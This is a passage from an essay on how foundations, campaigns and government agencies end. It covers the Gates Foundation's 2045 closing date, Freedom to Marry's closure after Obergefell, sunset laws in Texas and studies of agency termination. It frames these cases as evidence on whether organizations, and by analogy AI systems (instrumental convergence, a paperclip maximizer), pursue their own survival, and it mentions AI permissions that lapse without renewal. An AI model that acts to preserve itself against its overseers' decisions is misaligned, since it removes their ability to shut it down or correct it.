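Rosenwald set a final date in a written condition, whereas Olin relied more on trustees who shared his views. Rosenwald's trustees closed his fund before anyone needed to enforce the condition, and Olin's trustees did as he had wished. Neither group tried to continue, so Ostrower's less famous cases are better evidence on enforcement.

### The Gates Foundation's changing date

The Gates Foundation has repeatedly revised its plan to close, each time bringing the likely date nearer. Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates established it in 2000. In *My new deadline*, his May 2025 announcement, Gates recalls that the first charter required the foundation to close several decades after their deaths.

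In November 2006 the Gates Foundation announced that it would spend everything within 50 years of the death of the last of its three trustees, Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett. *Gates Foundation Announces That It Doesn’t Plan to Operate Forever* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2006) describes this as one of several changes made to accommodate Buffett's pledge of $31 billion. French Gates, the youngest trustee, was 42 at the time (Robelen, 2006, *Gates Foundation to Close Up 50 Years After Trustees’ Deaths*). If she lived to 85, the foundation could have lasted until 2099. It later shortened the 50 years to 20, which on the same assumption would have meant closing by about 2069.

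The 2025 announcement replaced this formula with a fixed date, 31 December 2045. Gates said he expected the foundation to spend more than $200 billion by then, about twice what it had given away in its first 25 years. Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Gates Foundation will double spending over next 20 years to accelerate progress* (2025) reports that the governing board confirmed the new date by changing the charter.

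A foundation that sets an end date must also spend fast enough to use up its money by then. Inside Philanthropy's *Think the Gates Foundation Is Too Influential?* (2023) estimated that the foundation's endowment and Gates's own fortune would together provide about $180 billion. The foundation was then planning to spend $9 billion a year, less than the roughly $11 billion that $180 billion would earn at a 6.1% return. If that return and spending continued for 25 years, it would have $290 billion left. To reach zero in that time, it would have to spend $14.2 billion a year.

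The current plan leaves much of this problem for later. In January 2026 the foundation announced a record budget of $9 billion, and The Independent's *In the face of aid cuts, Gates Foundation narrows its priorities* reports that it will keep spending at that level for five years, whatever the markets do. After spending that $45 billion, it would need to average more than $10 billion a year for 15 years to reach $200 billion by the end of 2045, and strong investment returns would raise that average. Unlike Atlantic, the Gates Foundation has fixed its budget for the first five years and will have to make any large adjustment afterwards. The foundation only estimates that it will have spent the money "roughly" by the end of 2045.

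The foundation has also had to restrain its own growth. Capital FM's *Gates Foundation Commits to Historic $9 Billion Annual Payout* (2026) reports the foundation's explanation that running costs were about 13% of spending in 2024 and would have approached 18% by the end of the decade without action. The board capped them at $1.25 billion a year, about 14% of the budget, and decided to cut up to 500 of the foundation's 2,375 posts by 2030. *One year after Bill Gates surprised with the choice to close* (Beasley, 2026) reports that Mark Suzman, the chief executive, called 500 a maximum, and that some of the posts are vacancies that may stay unfilled. The projected rise in costs fits the economists' expectation that organizations grow for internal reasons. But the board acted against the rise within a year of setting the new closing date, whereas Atlantic had let its staff keep growing.

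Suzman told the Associated Press in February 2026 that the foundation was taking on no new priorities and narrowing its existing ones. For example, it expects to end its work on digital financial services by 2030. It is still making large commitments within its remaining areas. La Nación's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* reports that in September 2026 the foundation pledged $1 billion over two years to widen access to artificial intelligence. The foundation has announced no further change to its closing date.

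### Who could postpone it

Gates has the most power over the date. He chairs the foundation and is the trustee of the separate trust that holds its endowment. The $200 billion exceeds that endowment, and the rest is due to come from his own fortune over time, so the plan also depends on his continuing to give. Beasley (2022), in *Deep dive*, reported that new bylaws left ultimate authority with Gates and French Gates as co-chairs. French Gates has since left. According to the Gates Foundation's *Board Governing Principles*, a trustee had to approve the rules the board works under.

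The charter did not prevent Gates and the board from changing the date in 2025, and they could presumably postpone it later. The stronger constraints on them are informal. Gates co-founded the Giving Pledge, which encourages very rich people to promise most of their wealth to charity, so a reversal would embarrass him. He also said he chose the new date partly to give the foundation's partners more certainty, and they will increasingly plan around it.

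Gates will turn 90 two months before the foundation is due to close. If he dies before then, the board will have a clear statement of what he wanted. Mintz and Hagle say that boards should depart from a donor's wishes about a foundation's lifespan only for compelling reasons, and should consult the state's attorney general before departing from them substantially. But they cite a 2020 study of the governing documents of the 50 largest American foundations, which concluded that boards have more freedom than they may realize and that many have amended their founders' intentions.

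The financier George Soros had intended to close his network of foundations, the Open Society Foundations, by 2010, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Letter from Vice President of Open Society Institute Explains Impact of Changes*. At his 75th birthday party in 2005, he announced that the network would continue indefinitely.

Soros explained his reasons in a 2011 essay. Like Atlantic's trustees, he worried that the organization would lose its entrepreneurial energy after its founder's death, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$18 Billion Vaults George Soros Into Stratosphere of Grant Makers*. But by then the network had become a substantial organization, and he had decided that closing it when he died would be excessively selfish. ThinkAdvisor's *George Soros Lays Out Goals for Open Society Foundations After His Death* (2011) quotes him as saying that capable people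 were devoting their lives to its work and that he had "no right to pull the rug out" from under them.

Soros kept his organization open for the sake of its employees, and this reason grew stronger as the organization grew. He removed the closing date without setting a new one, but he did not come to advocate permanence. "Perpetuity is too long," he says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *America’s Most Polarizing Big Donor Looks Back and Ahead to His Legacy*.

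Inside Philanthropy suggested in 2023 that the Gates Foundation would probably reconsider closing too, because people had come to see it as indispensable. Two years later, Gates instead chose an earlier closing date. That plan could still change, since Soros changed his mind only five years before his foundations were due to close, and the Gates Foundation has 19 years left.

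## Campaigns that closed after reaching their goal

A campaign for one change in the law can close because it has won, whereas foundations that spend down usually close because a date arrives or the money runs out, whether or not they have finished their work. Freedom to Marry, an American organization that worked to legalize same-sex marriage, closed on 29 February 2016 because it had won. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* on 26 June 2015 that same-sex couples had a constitutional right to marry anywhere in the country.

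Closures like this seem to be uncommon. Reason's *Gay Marriage Activist Group to Celebrate Victory by Shutting Down Forever* cites the sociologist Douglas McAdam, who said that activist groups far more often find a new cause, as the March of Dimes did when it turned from polio to birth defects. McAdam was giving an expert's impression, not a count. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash*, specialists similarly complain that nonprofits try to survive at all costs and look for a merger partner when things go badly.

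### From the promise to the last day

The lawyer Evan Wolfson set up Freedom to Marry with a 2001 grant of $2.5 million from the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, and it became independent in January 2003. *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis 2018) reports that the group's annual revenue stayed between $1.2 million and $1.5 million until 2009, though Soskis was unsure of some of the Haas figures. By 2015 its revenue was just under $6.5 million, according to InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-leaning groups, and it had about 30 employees. Its revenue therefore grew more than fourfold in the years before it closed. Instrumental convergence would predict this growth, since money and staff helped the group reach its goal. The group's closure counts only against the prediction that it would also try to survive.

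Evan Wolfson, the founder of Freedom to Marry, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gay-Rights Focus Turns to Stopping Violence and Intolerance* (2015) that the organization had always meant to shut down once it won. HuffPost's *Freedom To Marry Shares Lessons From Victorious Equality Campaign* gives the same account. But a radio report carried by WFDD just after the ruling says that closing had been the tentative plan for months, which suggests that the organization had long intended to close but had only recently worked out the details. The commitment seems to have been a public promise by Wolfson, not a legal clause.

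In January 2015, five months before the ruling, Wolfson told his employees that they would receive at least three months' pay after the Court decided. During that time they could work flexible hours and look for other jobs. He wanted them to concentrate on the campaign instead of worrying about what would happen to them if it succeeded.

Wolfson publicly confirmed the closure within days of the ruling (Smith, 2015). Freedom to Marry held a party in July, and the next morning he and his staff met to plan the shutdown. Most employees were to leave by December, with a few staying until February. By October, the organization had closed its Washington office and stopped raising money. It intended to give whatever was left to partner organizations.

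Wolfson also worked with other nonprofits to find jobs for his staff. He recalled that other groups messaged him with offers to hire his team as he marched in New York's gay pride parade, days after the ruling. Some employees moved to Freedom for All Americans, a new organization campaigning against discrimination, which worked for a time from Freedom to Marry's New York office.

The remaining employees spent their last months documenting how the campaign had worked. They gave its papers to Yale University and wrote analyses of its strategy, messages and advertisements for a permanent website. Historians at the University of California, Berkeley, recorded interviews with participants and expected to collect up to 100 hours. Dallas Voice reported that the organization sold its office furniture and that the organization's last day of business was 29 February.

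### What made closure possible

Outsiders could verify that Freedom to Marry had reached its goal without relying on the organization's own judgement. The Supreme Court's ruling was public, had a date and applied to every state. Reading the judgment once was enough to confirm that same-sex couples had the right to marry, so the organization did not need to keep checking its work, as Bostrom's paperclip maker could do forever. Atlantic's trustees could never have pointed to a comparable event for public health or ageing.

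Freedom to Marry's goal was easy to verify partly because Wolfson had defined it narrowly. After the ruling, some county clerks in Texas still refused to issue licences to same-sex couples. Reason reports that a sociologist thought the campaign might be closing too soon, and pointed out that some southern states had resisted school desegregation for years after the Supreme Court ordered it. If the goal had been for every couple to be able to get a licence without trouble, nobody could have said exactly when the campaign had reached it.

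Donors also had grounds to object if the organization carried on. The Ford Foundation's *General support to end the exclusion of same-sex couples from marriage* records a $1 million grant that ran from February 2014 to January 2016. A donor to that cause could reasonably have asked why Freedom to Marry still wanted more money in 2017. The promise to close made this question harder to avoid. Funders evidently noticed that Wolfson kept the promise, since the research director of Funders for LGBTQ Issues, a network of grantmakers, praised him for not keeping the organization going indefinitely. Wolfson believed the promise helped the campaign succeed, but this is hard to test.

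Freedom to Marry probably could have continued, though only by choosing a new goal. Other groups were competing for its staff, and donors went on to support Freedom for All Americans for years. The promise to close mattered mainly because it ruled out a change of goal. Equality Maryland, a state group, had to cut back its operations when funding fell after its main victories, according to the Washington Blade. If Freedom to Marry had faced the same prospect, its promise might have made no difference, and it would fail the test that an organization must have been able to continue.

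The third condition was that other organizations could employ the staff and take up the wider cause. Lambda Legal, which litigates for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) people, launched a website to track places that resisted the ruling. The president of the Human Rights Campaign, the country's largest LGBT advocacy group, flew to Texas because of the clerks. Wolfson could therefore close his organization and leave others to defend the victory. His employees had less reason to resist the closure than Niskanen's theory assumes, because their careers did not depend on one employer. The pay Freedom to Marry guaranteed them was much less generous than Atlantic's severance, but it seems to have been enough.

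The Human Rights Campaign did not shrink after the ruling. A spokesman said it would turn to other issues, such as laws against discrimination. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had also fought for same-sex marriage in court, moved on to other work too. Both organizations still had plenty to do under their existing missions. The ACLU's *Annual Report 2014* (2014) discusses marriage alongside abortion and voting rights and calls the organization "America's guardian of liberty", a role that no court ruling could complete. The Human Rights Campaign (2014) had begun an $8.5 million programme to advance equality in the South before the marriage ruling. Their survival is therefore little evidence of whether they would have tried to survive without any work left.

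Freedom to Marry could close because larger organizations with open-ended missions stayed open. The movement kept most of its people and gained a new campaign, so the case is better evidence about single organizations than about the movements they belong to.

### When members disagree about whether they have won

In 1865, the American Anti-Slavery Society had to decide whether the end of slavery completed its work. Congress had passed the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, but too few states had ratified it for it to take effect. *Annual Meeting of the American Anti-Slavery Society*, a notice to members by Garrison, Phillips and Burleigh that April, described three opinions. Some members wanted to dissolve the Society at its May meeting because ratification was almost certain. Others wanted to wait for the official proclamation, and others wanted to continue until Black Americans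 had all their civil rights.

William Lloyd Garrison, the Society's president, favoured dissolution. Henry Clarke Wright wrote to him that March, arguing that the Society should end along with slavery. Shortly before the meeting, another ally, Oliver Johnson, wrote to urge Garrison to make clear that they would be dissolving the Society to meet their duties better under new conditions, not to shirk them.

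Wendell Phillips led the other side, telling the meeting that Black Americans needed the right to vote. The abolitionist Charles Lenox Remond supported him. In a letter the next day, Garrison dismissed Remond's speech as fault-finding. The members sided with Phillips. According to the Liberator Files' *Continued record of AASS meeting*, the audience applauded wildly when a committee then nominated Garrison for another term as president. He declined because he thought the Society should no longer exist, and the members elected Phillips instead.

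Garrison and Phillips disagreed more about what counted as success than about waiting until victory was certain. The states completed ratification in December 1865, so slavery was already illegal throughout the country when Garrison proposed dissolving the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society the following month. Phillips defeated him there too (Osborne, *In Boston, the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society rejects a proposal to disband*). Phillips and his supporters considered abolition only part of the task.

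The economists' explanation for why organizations persist doesn't fit this case well. Garrison, the Society's president, wanted to close it, and those who kept it open did so because of what they thought Black Americans still needed. According to *Phillips, Wendell* (Stewart, 2000), Garrison and his supporters retired when it stayed open, leaving Phillips with a much depleted organization. Phillips worked for Black equality until 1870, when the states ratified the Fifteenth Amendment, which bars racial discrimination in voting, and the Society disbanded.

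Phillips, like Garrison, eventually accepted a legal change as the end of the Society's work, but he waited for a later one. That change did not secure the vote in practice, since southern states kept most Black citizens from voting for generations. If the Society had insisted on seeing equal rights in practice, it would have had reason to continue for another century. An organization that stops at a change in the law can close sooner, but many of the people it meant to help may still be without the rights it sought for them. A verifiable goal makes it easier to tell when to stop, but the organization may still have chosen the wrong goal.

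### Victories that can be reversed

The Anti-Corn Law League closed after winning the repeal of the Corn Laws and reopened when the repeal seemed to be in danger. It had campaigned since 1839 against these laws, which restricted grain imports into Britain and kept bread expensive. In June 1846 Parliament passed an act to repeal them, though some duty would remain until February 1849. On 2 July the League's leaders met in Manchester Town Hall, where they agreed to a proposal by Richard Cobden, a manufacturer and member of Parliament, to suspend the League's "active operations" and settle its affairs.

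The League's leaders themselves decided to count the passage of the act as success, though the full repeal took effect almost three years later. Success also did not require the League to have won repeal alone. The historian Norman McCord argues in *Anti-Corn Law League* that the League could never have secured repeal by its own power and that people exaggerated its part in the final crisis.

Mongredien's *History of the Free-Trade Movement in England*, an admiring account from 1881, says that the League closed with £200,000 at its command. Much of this was probably unpaid pledges rather than cash. Supporters had pledged £250,000, and the meeting released them from their pledges after they had paid a first instalment of 20%, which left exactly £200,000 unpaid. The League still had a strong claim to this money and chose not to collect it. The Journal of Liberal History's *The Anti-Corn Law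 League is wound up* records that Cobden received £75,000 in recognition of the financial burden he had carried, and that every member of the council received a silver tea and coffee service.

In February 1852 the Earl of Derby, who had opposed repeal, became prime minister. Early in March, 400 to 500 people met in Manchester to restore the League under its old rules. The Watchman's *Revival of the Anti-Corn-Law League* reports that the chairman said its members had closed it believing they would never need it again. They opened a subscription and had promises of £27,500 within about 25 minutes. Cobden insisted that the revived League confine itself to the Corn Laws. Its members planned to oppose candidates who wanted to bring back the duty and to petition the Queen for an election.

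Derby's government said it would not restore protection without a large majority in favour. According to Mongredien, the election that year did not produce one, and a Liberal government took office. The duties never returned in their old form.

The League had not campaigned for nearly six years and returned only because of a specific threat to what it had won, so its revival does not show that it had never really ended. The speed of the revival also helps explain why its leaders could risk closing it. An organization has less reason to stay open to protect a victory if its members still know one another, its rules still exist and its supporters will pay at short notice. It can reopen if a threat appears, and until then it avoids the yearly expense of staying open.

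Freedom to Marry's victory faced a similar threat in 2022, when the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion and made the right to same-sex marriage look less secure. Freedom to Marry did not reopen, but Freedom for All Americans helped win Republican votes for the Respect for Marriage Act, which gave same-sex marriages legal protection that did not depend on the Court's 2015 ruling. Its *Final Report* (Freedom for All Americans, 2023) notes that 10 of the 12 Republican senators who supported the act were already among its lobbying targets. This is the group's own account, but it shows that former allies and employees were available to defend the victory after the original organization had closed.

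### A date in place of a finished goal

Jubilee 2000, a British-led coalition, campaigned to cancel the unpayable debts of the world's poorest countries by 2000. It closed at the end of that year, as planned. By then it had networks in more than 60 countries, and over 20 million people had signed its petition. But only about a third of the $300 billion it wanted creditors to cancel was scheduled for cancellation, according to Christianity Today's *Jubilee 2000 Will Disband as Planned But Its Work Will Continue* (2000). Tanzania, which had already received some relief, was still spending more on its debt each year than on health or education.

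Jubilee 2000 closed according to the date its founders had chosen. Anyone could verify that date, but judging whether the campaign had met its goal was harder because people could disagree about which debts a country was unable to pay. Co-founder Martin Dent recalled in *For A Change* that he had wanted complete or nearly complete cancellation for countries with an annual income below $765 per person, and partial cancellation for those with up to $2,000.

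The deadline gave campaigners a timetable for putting pressure on creditors and measuring progress, according to Advocacy International, the organization of the campaign's director, Ann Pettifor. But it also meant that creditors knew how long they had to hold out. In October 2000, Probe International's *Third World debt may soon lose the spotlight* suggested that some officials at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund were counting the days until the campaign ended. A campaign that promises to stop after winning doesn't have this problem, because its opponents can't bring the end nearer by waiting.

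Jubilee 2000 avoided the problem because its work continued after it closed. Pettifor was to lead Jubilee Plus, a permanent body supporting campaigns on debt, while her deputy, Adrian Lovett, led Drop the Debt, a short campaign aimed at the July 2001 summit of the leading industrial countries. Several of the aid agencies behind the old coalition promised to support its continuing activities. Eldis' *Jubilee Debt Campaign* (2020) credits successor organizations with helping to secure a major debt relief agreement in 2005. Roodman, who places the campaign in a longer history of efforts to cancel debt, calls its end "symbolic". Jubilee 2000 closed on time, but it fails the successor test because its leaders kept pursuing the same unfinished goal.

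### Staff who regroup

Freedom for All Americans also makes it hard to say whether Freedom to Marry really ended. WFDD's report called the newer group "a kind of a reincarnation" of Freedom to Marry, with a similar strategy and many of the same people. Other alumni, including Wolfson, later campaigned for same-sex marriage abroad through a fund called Freedom to Marry Global.

Freedom to Marry differed from Jubilee 2000 in two important ways. It had achieved its goal, and its successor took up a different one, a federal law against discrimination. It also planned to divide its leftover money among several partners, and only some of its employees joined the new group. Its skills and relationships survived, but no single organization inherited all of them.

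Other closures from the same period are less convincing examples. The American Foundation for Equal Rights, which had fought California's ban on same-sex marriage in court, also closed in 2015. Its announcement, published in The Advocate (2015), promised its remaining resources to a campaign for the Equality Act, a proposed federal law against discrimination. The Human Rights Campaign was leading that campaign under Chad Griffin, a co-founder of the foundation. This closure resembles a merger into a larger group more than a disappearance. The Empire State Pride Agenda, a New York group, announced that it would wind down after 25 years because it had achieved its main priorities. According to Metro Weekly's *Empire State Pride Agenda closing down operations*, the group kept its political action committee, which raises and spends money for elections, to protect its gains.

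Freedom for All Americans was meant to be temporary. The 19th (2023) says the campaign's founders had planned to run it for a few months. It lasted about eight years. Its leaders expected Hillary Clinton to win the presidency in 2016 and hoped to pass a federal law soon afterwards. When Donald Trump won instead, its boards voted to extend the campaign until after the next presidential election. The House of Representatives later passed the Equality Act twice, but the Senate never did.

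A verifiable goal can therefore give an organization a reason to stay open as well as a reason to close. Freedom for All Americans could tell that it had not won, which gave its boards a good reason to continue, but they did not extend the campaign a second time. It ended in early 2023, after the end of the Congress in which it had hoped to succeed. Money was still coming in as late as 2021, when the campaign and its education fund reported revenues of more than $2.8 million and $6.2 million, respectively. Even if Freedom for All Americans is treated as a continuation of Freedom to Marry, the combined organization chose to close. Freedom for All Americans planned to give its remaining money to older LGBT groups, several of which were still campaigning for the Equality Act.

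## Sunset clauses and the survival of government agencies

Unlike the leaders of Freedom to Marry, who closed their own campaign, the people who run a government agency usually can't close it themselves. That decision belongs to a legislature, a president or a minister, and it may never come up. A sunset clause forces a decision by making an agency, power or law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for a state government in 1976, Texas followed in 1977, and 36 American states had adopted one by 1981, according to Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States*.

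### How the Texas law works

Under the Texas Sunset Act, each agency covered ceases to exist on a date set in law unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. Before that date, the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, reviews the agency and recommends what to do with it.

The review begins with the agency's self-evaluation report. The commission's staff of about 30 then spend three to eight months studying the agency. They ask whether the state still needs it and, if so, how it could work better. They must also consider whether abolishing it would cost Texas federal money, which could be a reason to keep an agency that does little good. After the staff publish their findings, the commission holds a public hearing, votes on each recommendation and turns its decisions into a bill. The bill goes through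 both houses like any other, and the governor can veto it. If no bill becomes law, the agency keeps its full powers for a year while it winds down. Its property and records then go to another state agency.

An ordinary agency continues if legislators do nothing, and anyone who wants to abolish it has to get a bill through both houses. McNeely points out in *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* that it is much easier to kill a bill than to pass one. The agency's defenders need only block the bill at one stage, for example by keeping it in committee. A sunset clause gives this advantage to the agency's opponents, because the agency ends unless legislators pass a bill to renew it. Permissions for AI agents can work the same way, lapsing unless a person renews them.

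This reversal makes it harder to preserve an agency, though the agency and the businesses that benefit from it have just as much interest in its survival. Florida's Public Service Commission, for example, had controlled since 1929 who could run a trucking business within the state and what they could charge. According to a report in the files of the Alaska Legislature, this power expired under Florida's sunset law in 1980, despite vigorous lobbying by the Florida Trucking Association and other groups. Without the sunset law, these groups could have kept it by blocking a repeal. The commission itself continued to operate.

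The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2023) lists 131 agencies due for review over the following 12 years, but the sunset process cannot abolish a few of them, including river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution. Most courts and universities are not subject to the process. An agency cannot extend its own life, but the Legislature can change any agency's sunset date in any session.

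### What the reviews have ended

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The Legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright as a result (about 7% of reviews) and abolished another 54 but transferred or consolidated their functions (9%). The share of agencies that eventually closed must be higher, since the state has reviewed many of them more than once. Results were similar in the 1989 session, when the Legislature considered 27 agencies subject to abolition, according to the commission's *Analysis of Sunset Legislation* (1989). It continued 22, abolished three outright and abolished two while transferring their functions.

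Only the outright abolitions clearly pass the successor test. In the other cases, an agency can end while its work continues elsewhere, as happened with the Texas Lottery Commission. Reviewers found that the commission had often been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future, and in 2025 the Legislature ended it by declining to pass a sunset bill. But a separate law moved the state lottery and the regulation of charitable bingo to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation.

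Transfers can also make the surviving agencies larger, so the number of abolished agencies can rise while the same work accumulates in fewer of them. When that department came up for its own review in 2020–21, decades of receiving new or troubled programmes had strained its ability to take on more. The Legislature responded by cutting 29 of the licences the department administered.

McNeely reports that states nationwide terminated about 13% of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989, roughly the same share as in Texas. He attributes the figure to the National Conference of State Legislatures. It may come from a 1990 count by the political scientist Richard Kearney, cited by Daniels, which found that states had terminated 325 bodies under sunset laws by January 1989. This connection is a guess, but if it is right, states must have conducted about 2,500 reviews. It is also unclear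 whether the 13% includes agencies whose functions moved elsewhere.

Most of the terminations came early. Daniels also cites a survey by the campaign group Common Cause, which counted 271 terminations in the first six years. If the two counts are comparable, states ended only about 54 more bodies in the following six or seven years. The first reviews probably removed boards that nobody wanted to defend, leaving agencies with more support. *Agency Heads’ Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA*, a survey of Texas agencies, suggests that agencies with more influence and a stronger constituency can easily resist change.

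Later results vary widely between states. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected 505 reviews from 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014, and found that 21% ended in elimination. Ohio makes up much of this because it reviews a large number of small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the rate was about 11%, and Texas accounted for 14 of the remaining 25 eliminations. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware eliminated nothing in the years covered.

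The number of terminations is a poor measure of whether a government shrank, because a legislature can create agencies while it closes others. By the time of Kearney's survey, Florida had terminated 90 agencies under its sunset law and had created 104 new ones. Baugus and Bose cite a dissertation by Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than states without them, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The Texas commission claims that its reviews have saved or raised $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every $1 spent on the commission. Waller and the commission could both be right, because savings of that size over 40 years are tiny beside the budget of a large state and would hardly appear in a comparison of total spending.

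By 1990, 12 of the 36 states that had adopted sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. Kearney found that most of these 12 had weak legislatures, where part-time members with few professional staff struggled to complete the reviews. A 2001 survey described in the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) found that half of the 32 responding states that had ever used sunset reviews had dropped them. South Carolina stopped in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programmes. Because agencies expire by default under sunset laws, legislatures that can't review agencies properly have to either renew them without much thought or let useful ones end.

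### The objection that renewal bills must pass

Critics of the Texas process argue that it has become a way of enlarging government. *Sunset Review*, a guide for legislators from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, says that the commission eliminated many archaic or duplicative agencies at first but now eliminates few. According to the guide, because a renewal bill must pass for an important agency to survive, interest groups can attach provisions that legislators would reject in a separate vote.

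This objection predates the guide. In 1993 the Texas governor, Ann Richards, was trying to reform the state's insurance regulator when it came up for review. Her appointees complained that their staff spent much of their time supplying information to the sunset commission, while lobbyists tried to use the renewal bill to undo her changes. She called the process "the lobbyists' full-employment act". The review of the Public Utility Commission turned into a fight over whether to deregulate telephone companies. Senator Ike Harris, who had served twice on the sunset commission, introduced a bill to abolish it, with support from Richards and the leaders of both houses, but the sunset commission survived.

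The commission responds that the Legislature has openly debated the sunset process several times and has always concluded that its advantages strongly outweigh its disadvantages. It adds that specialists from other state legislatures reviewed its work in 2015 and described it as a leader among states, and that 80% of its recommendations for changes in the law have passed since 2001. These points don't show how often lobbyists attach their own provisions, and recommendations in bills that must pass would be expected to have a high pass rate. A better reply to the charge of enlarging government is that sunset bills in the two sessions before 2025 removed 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 people and businesses, including those for guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers.

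The Texas Public Policy Foundation proposes repealing the parts of the law that it says make renewal bills "must pass", and restricting the commission mainly to deciding whether to keep, merge or abolish an agency. Legislators have to pass a renewal bill or the agency will expire, so removing that pressure would remove the sunset clause's main effect. Limiting what the bill can contain would keep the pressure and leave less room for bargaining, but it would also make the reviews less useful for the agencies that the state keeps, which are most of them.

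The sunset commission itself continues unless the Legislature passes a bill to abolish it, as agencies did before the sunset law. The failed attempt to abolish it in 1993 is a small example of the difficulty the law was meant to overcome.

### How often agencies end without a clause

Judging whether sunset clauses make much difference requires knowing how often agencies end without them. For a long time the standard answer came from Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which found that about 15% of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had gone by 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) notes that Kaufman acknowledged his sample was heavily biased towards continuity. It consisted largely of old organizations that performed core functions of the state. It also left out every agency that began after 1923 and ended before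 1973, so it was bound to miss many short-lived ones.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following agencies from their creation. He listed 426 federal agencies established between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them, or 59%, had ended by the close of 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gave 59% when it reported his study. Lewis himself printed 62%, with 38% still operating, which seems to be a mistake because it doesn't match his own count. In a later analysis of the corrected data, which excluded temporary agencies, 227 of 398 had ended, or 57%.

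Even 59% overstates how much government came to an end. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, location and functions as a distinct organization. Its employees and some of its work might continue elsewhere, and he says they usually do. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. The Bureau of Mines, which Congress closed in the same period, ended more completely, losing its staff and most of its functions.

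These figures can be compared with the Texas results over 12 years, the usual interval between sunset reviews. Lewis's agencies were at risk of termination for a combined 6,550 years, so about 3.8% of them ended in an average year. At that rate, about 37% would end within 12 years, compared with about 4% at Kaufman's rate. Texas abolished an agency after about 16% of its reviews, counting agencies whose functions moved elsewhere, which is higher than Kaufman's rate but lower than Lewis's. Lewis's agencies were probably more fragile than the typical Texas agency, because they were all new at the start and many depended on an executive order that the next president could cancel. The lower Texas rate therefore doesn't show that sunset clauses protect agencies, and a list of abolished agencies doesn't show that the clauses caused the abolitions.

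### Age, politics and performance

Downs expected the risk of death to fall as a bureau ages, because it has more time to find allies. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk first rises, peaks about five years after an agency begins, and then mostly declines. The risk also rises briefly at 28 years, but few agencies in the data were that old, so this may mean nothing.

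Their explanation is that politicians learn slowly. Nobody knows in advance how often a new agency will bungle its work or act against the wishes of those who created it, and the evidence comes from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Closing an agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so it makes sense to wait for more evidence. In their model, a politician keeps track of

S(t) = z₀ + Z(t) − λt

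where Z(t) is the loss an agency has caused by age t, λ is the loss the average agency causes each year, and z₀ is a starting value. The politician closes the agency once S(t) passes a threshold, which equals the cost of closing it plus the value of waiting to learn more. A new agency has seldom had time to do that much damage. An old agency that has never reached the threshold is probably a fairly reliable one, and some never reach it at all.

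Downs was therefore wrong about an agency's first years but roughly right about the later ones. If state agencies follow the same pattern, a first sunset review at 12 years comes after the ordinary risk of closure has begun to fall. By forcing a decision, the review would then matter most for agencies that politicians had stopped thinking about.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that governments close fewer agencies when deficits are high. The model predicts this because closing an agency, even to save money, requires short-run spending on severance pay, relocation and concessions to the agency's supporters.

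Political opposition raises an agency's risk of termination. Lewis estimates that the risk is 67% higher in any year when the president belongs to a different party from the one in office when the agency began. The risk more than triples if one party controlled the whole government when the agency was created and the other party controls it now. Agencies that Congress creates by statute are about half as likely to end as those that the executive creates.

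*The Politics of Agency Death* (James et al., 2015) studied the UK government's executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to terminate agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be terminated than those that met them, and the replacements for terminated agencies performed no better. *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) examined 723 British public bodies and found that governments were less likely to terminate those meant to reassure people that regulation would stay consistent.

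Most of these agencies were closed by their opponents rather than by their own choice. Lewis's results are strong evidence against Downs's hypothesis that bureaus rarely die, but they are compatible with bureaus trying to survive, and they show that these efforts often fail when an agency's opponents take power. The total number of federal agencies still rose steadily over the period because politicians created them faster than they closed them.

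An agency that expires under a sunset clause is a better example of self-limitation only if it had the clause from the start. Texas applied its 1977 act to existing agencies, so their limit came from outside, years after they were created.

### Agencies meant to be temporary

Agencies that were temporary from the start provide the best evidence on whether a built-in limit works. Lewis's estimates imply that, other things equal, their risk of ending in a given year was nearly four times that of other agencies. This is reassuring but not very surprising, since their founders planned for them to close.

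Boin and colleagues found much weaker results for the New Deal, the programme of relief and reform that President Franklin Roosevelt began in 1933. Of the 63 federal organizations established in his first term, 11 had a sunset clause, which the researchers identified by an official cutoff date or a fixed budget. Although they were meant to be short-lived, these 11 lasted an average of 21.6 years, compared with 29.8 for the others. After allowing for other differences, the researchers found no significant effect from sunset clauses.

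But 11 organizations are too few to settle the question. The central estimate is that a sunset clause raised the yearly risk of termination by about 80%, with a margin of error from a reduction of about 20% to a fourfold increase. That range includes Lewis's result, so the two studies don't really conflict, although only Lewis's provides good evidence of an effect.

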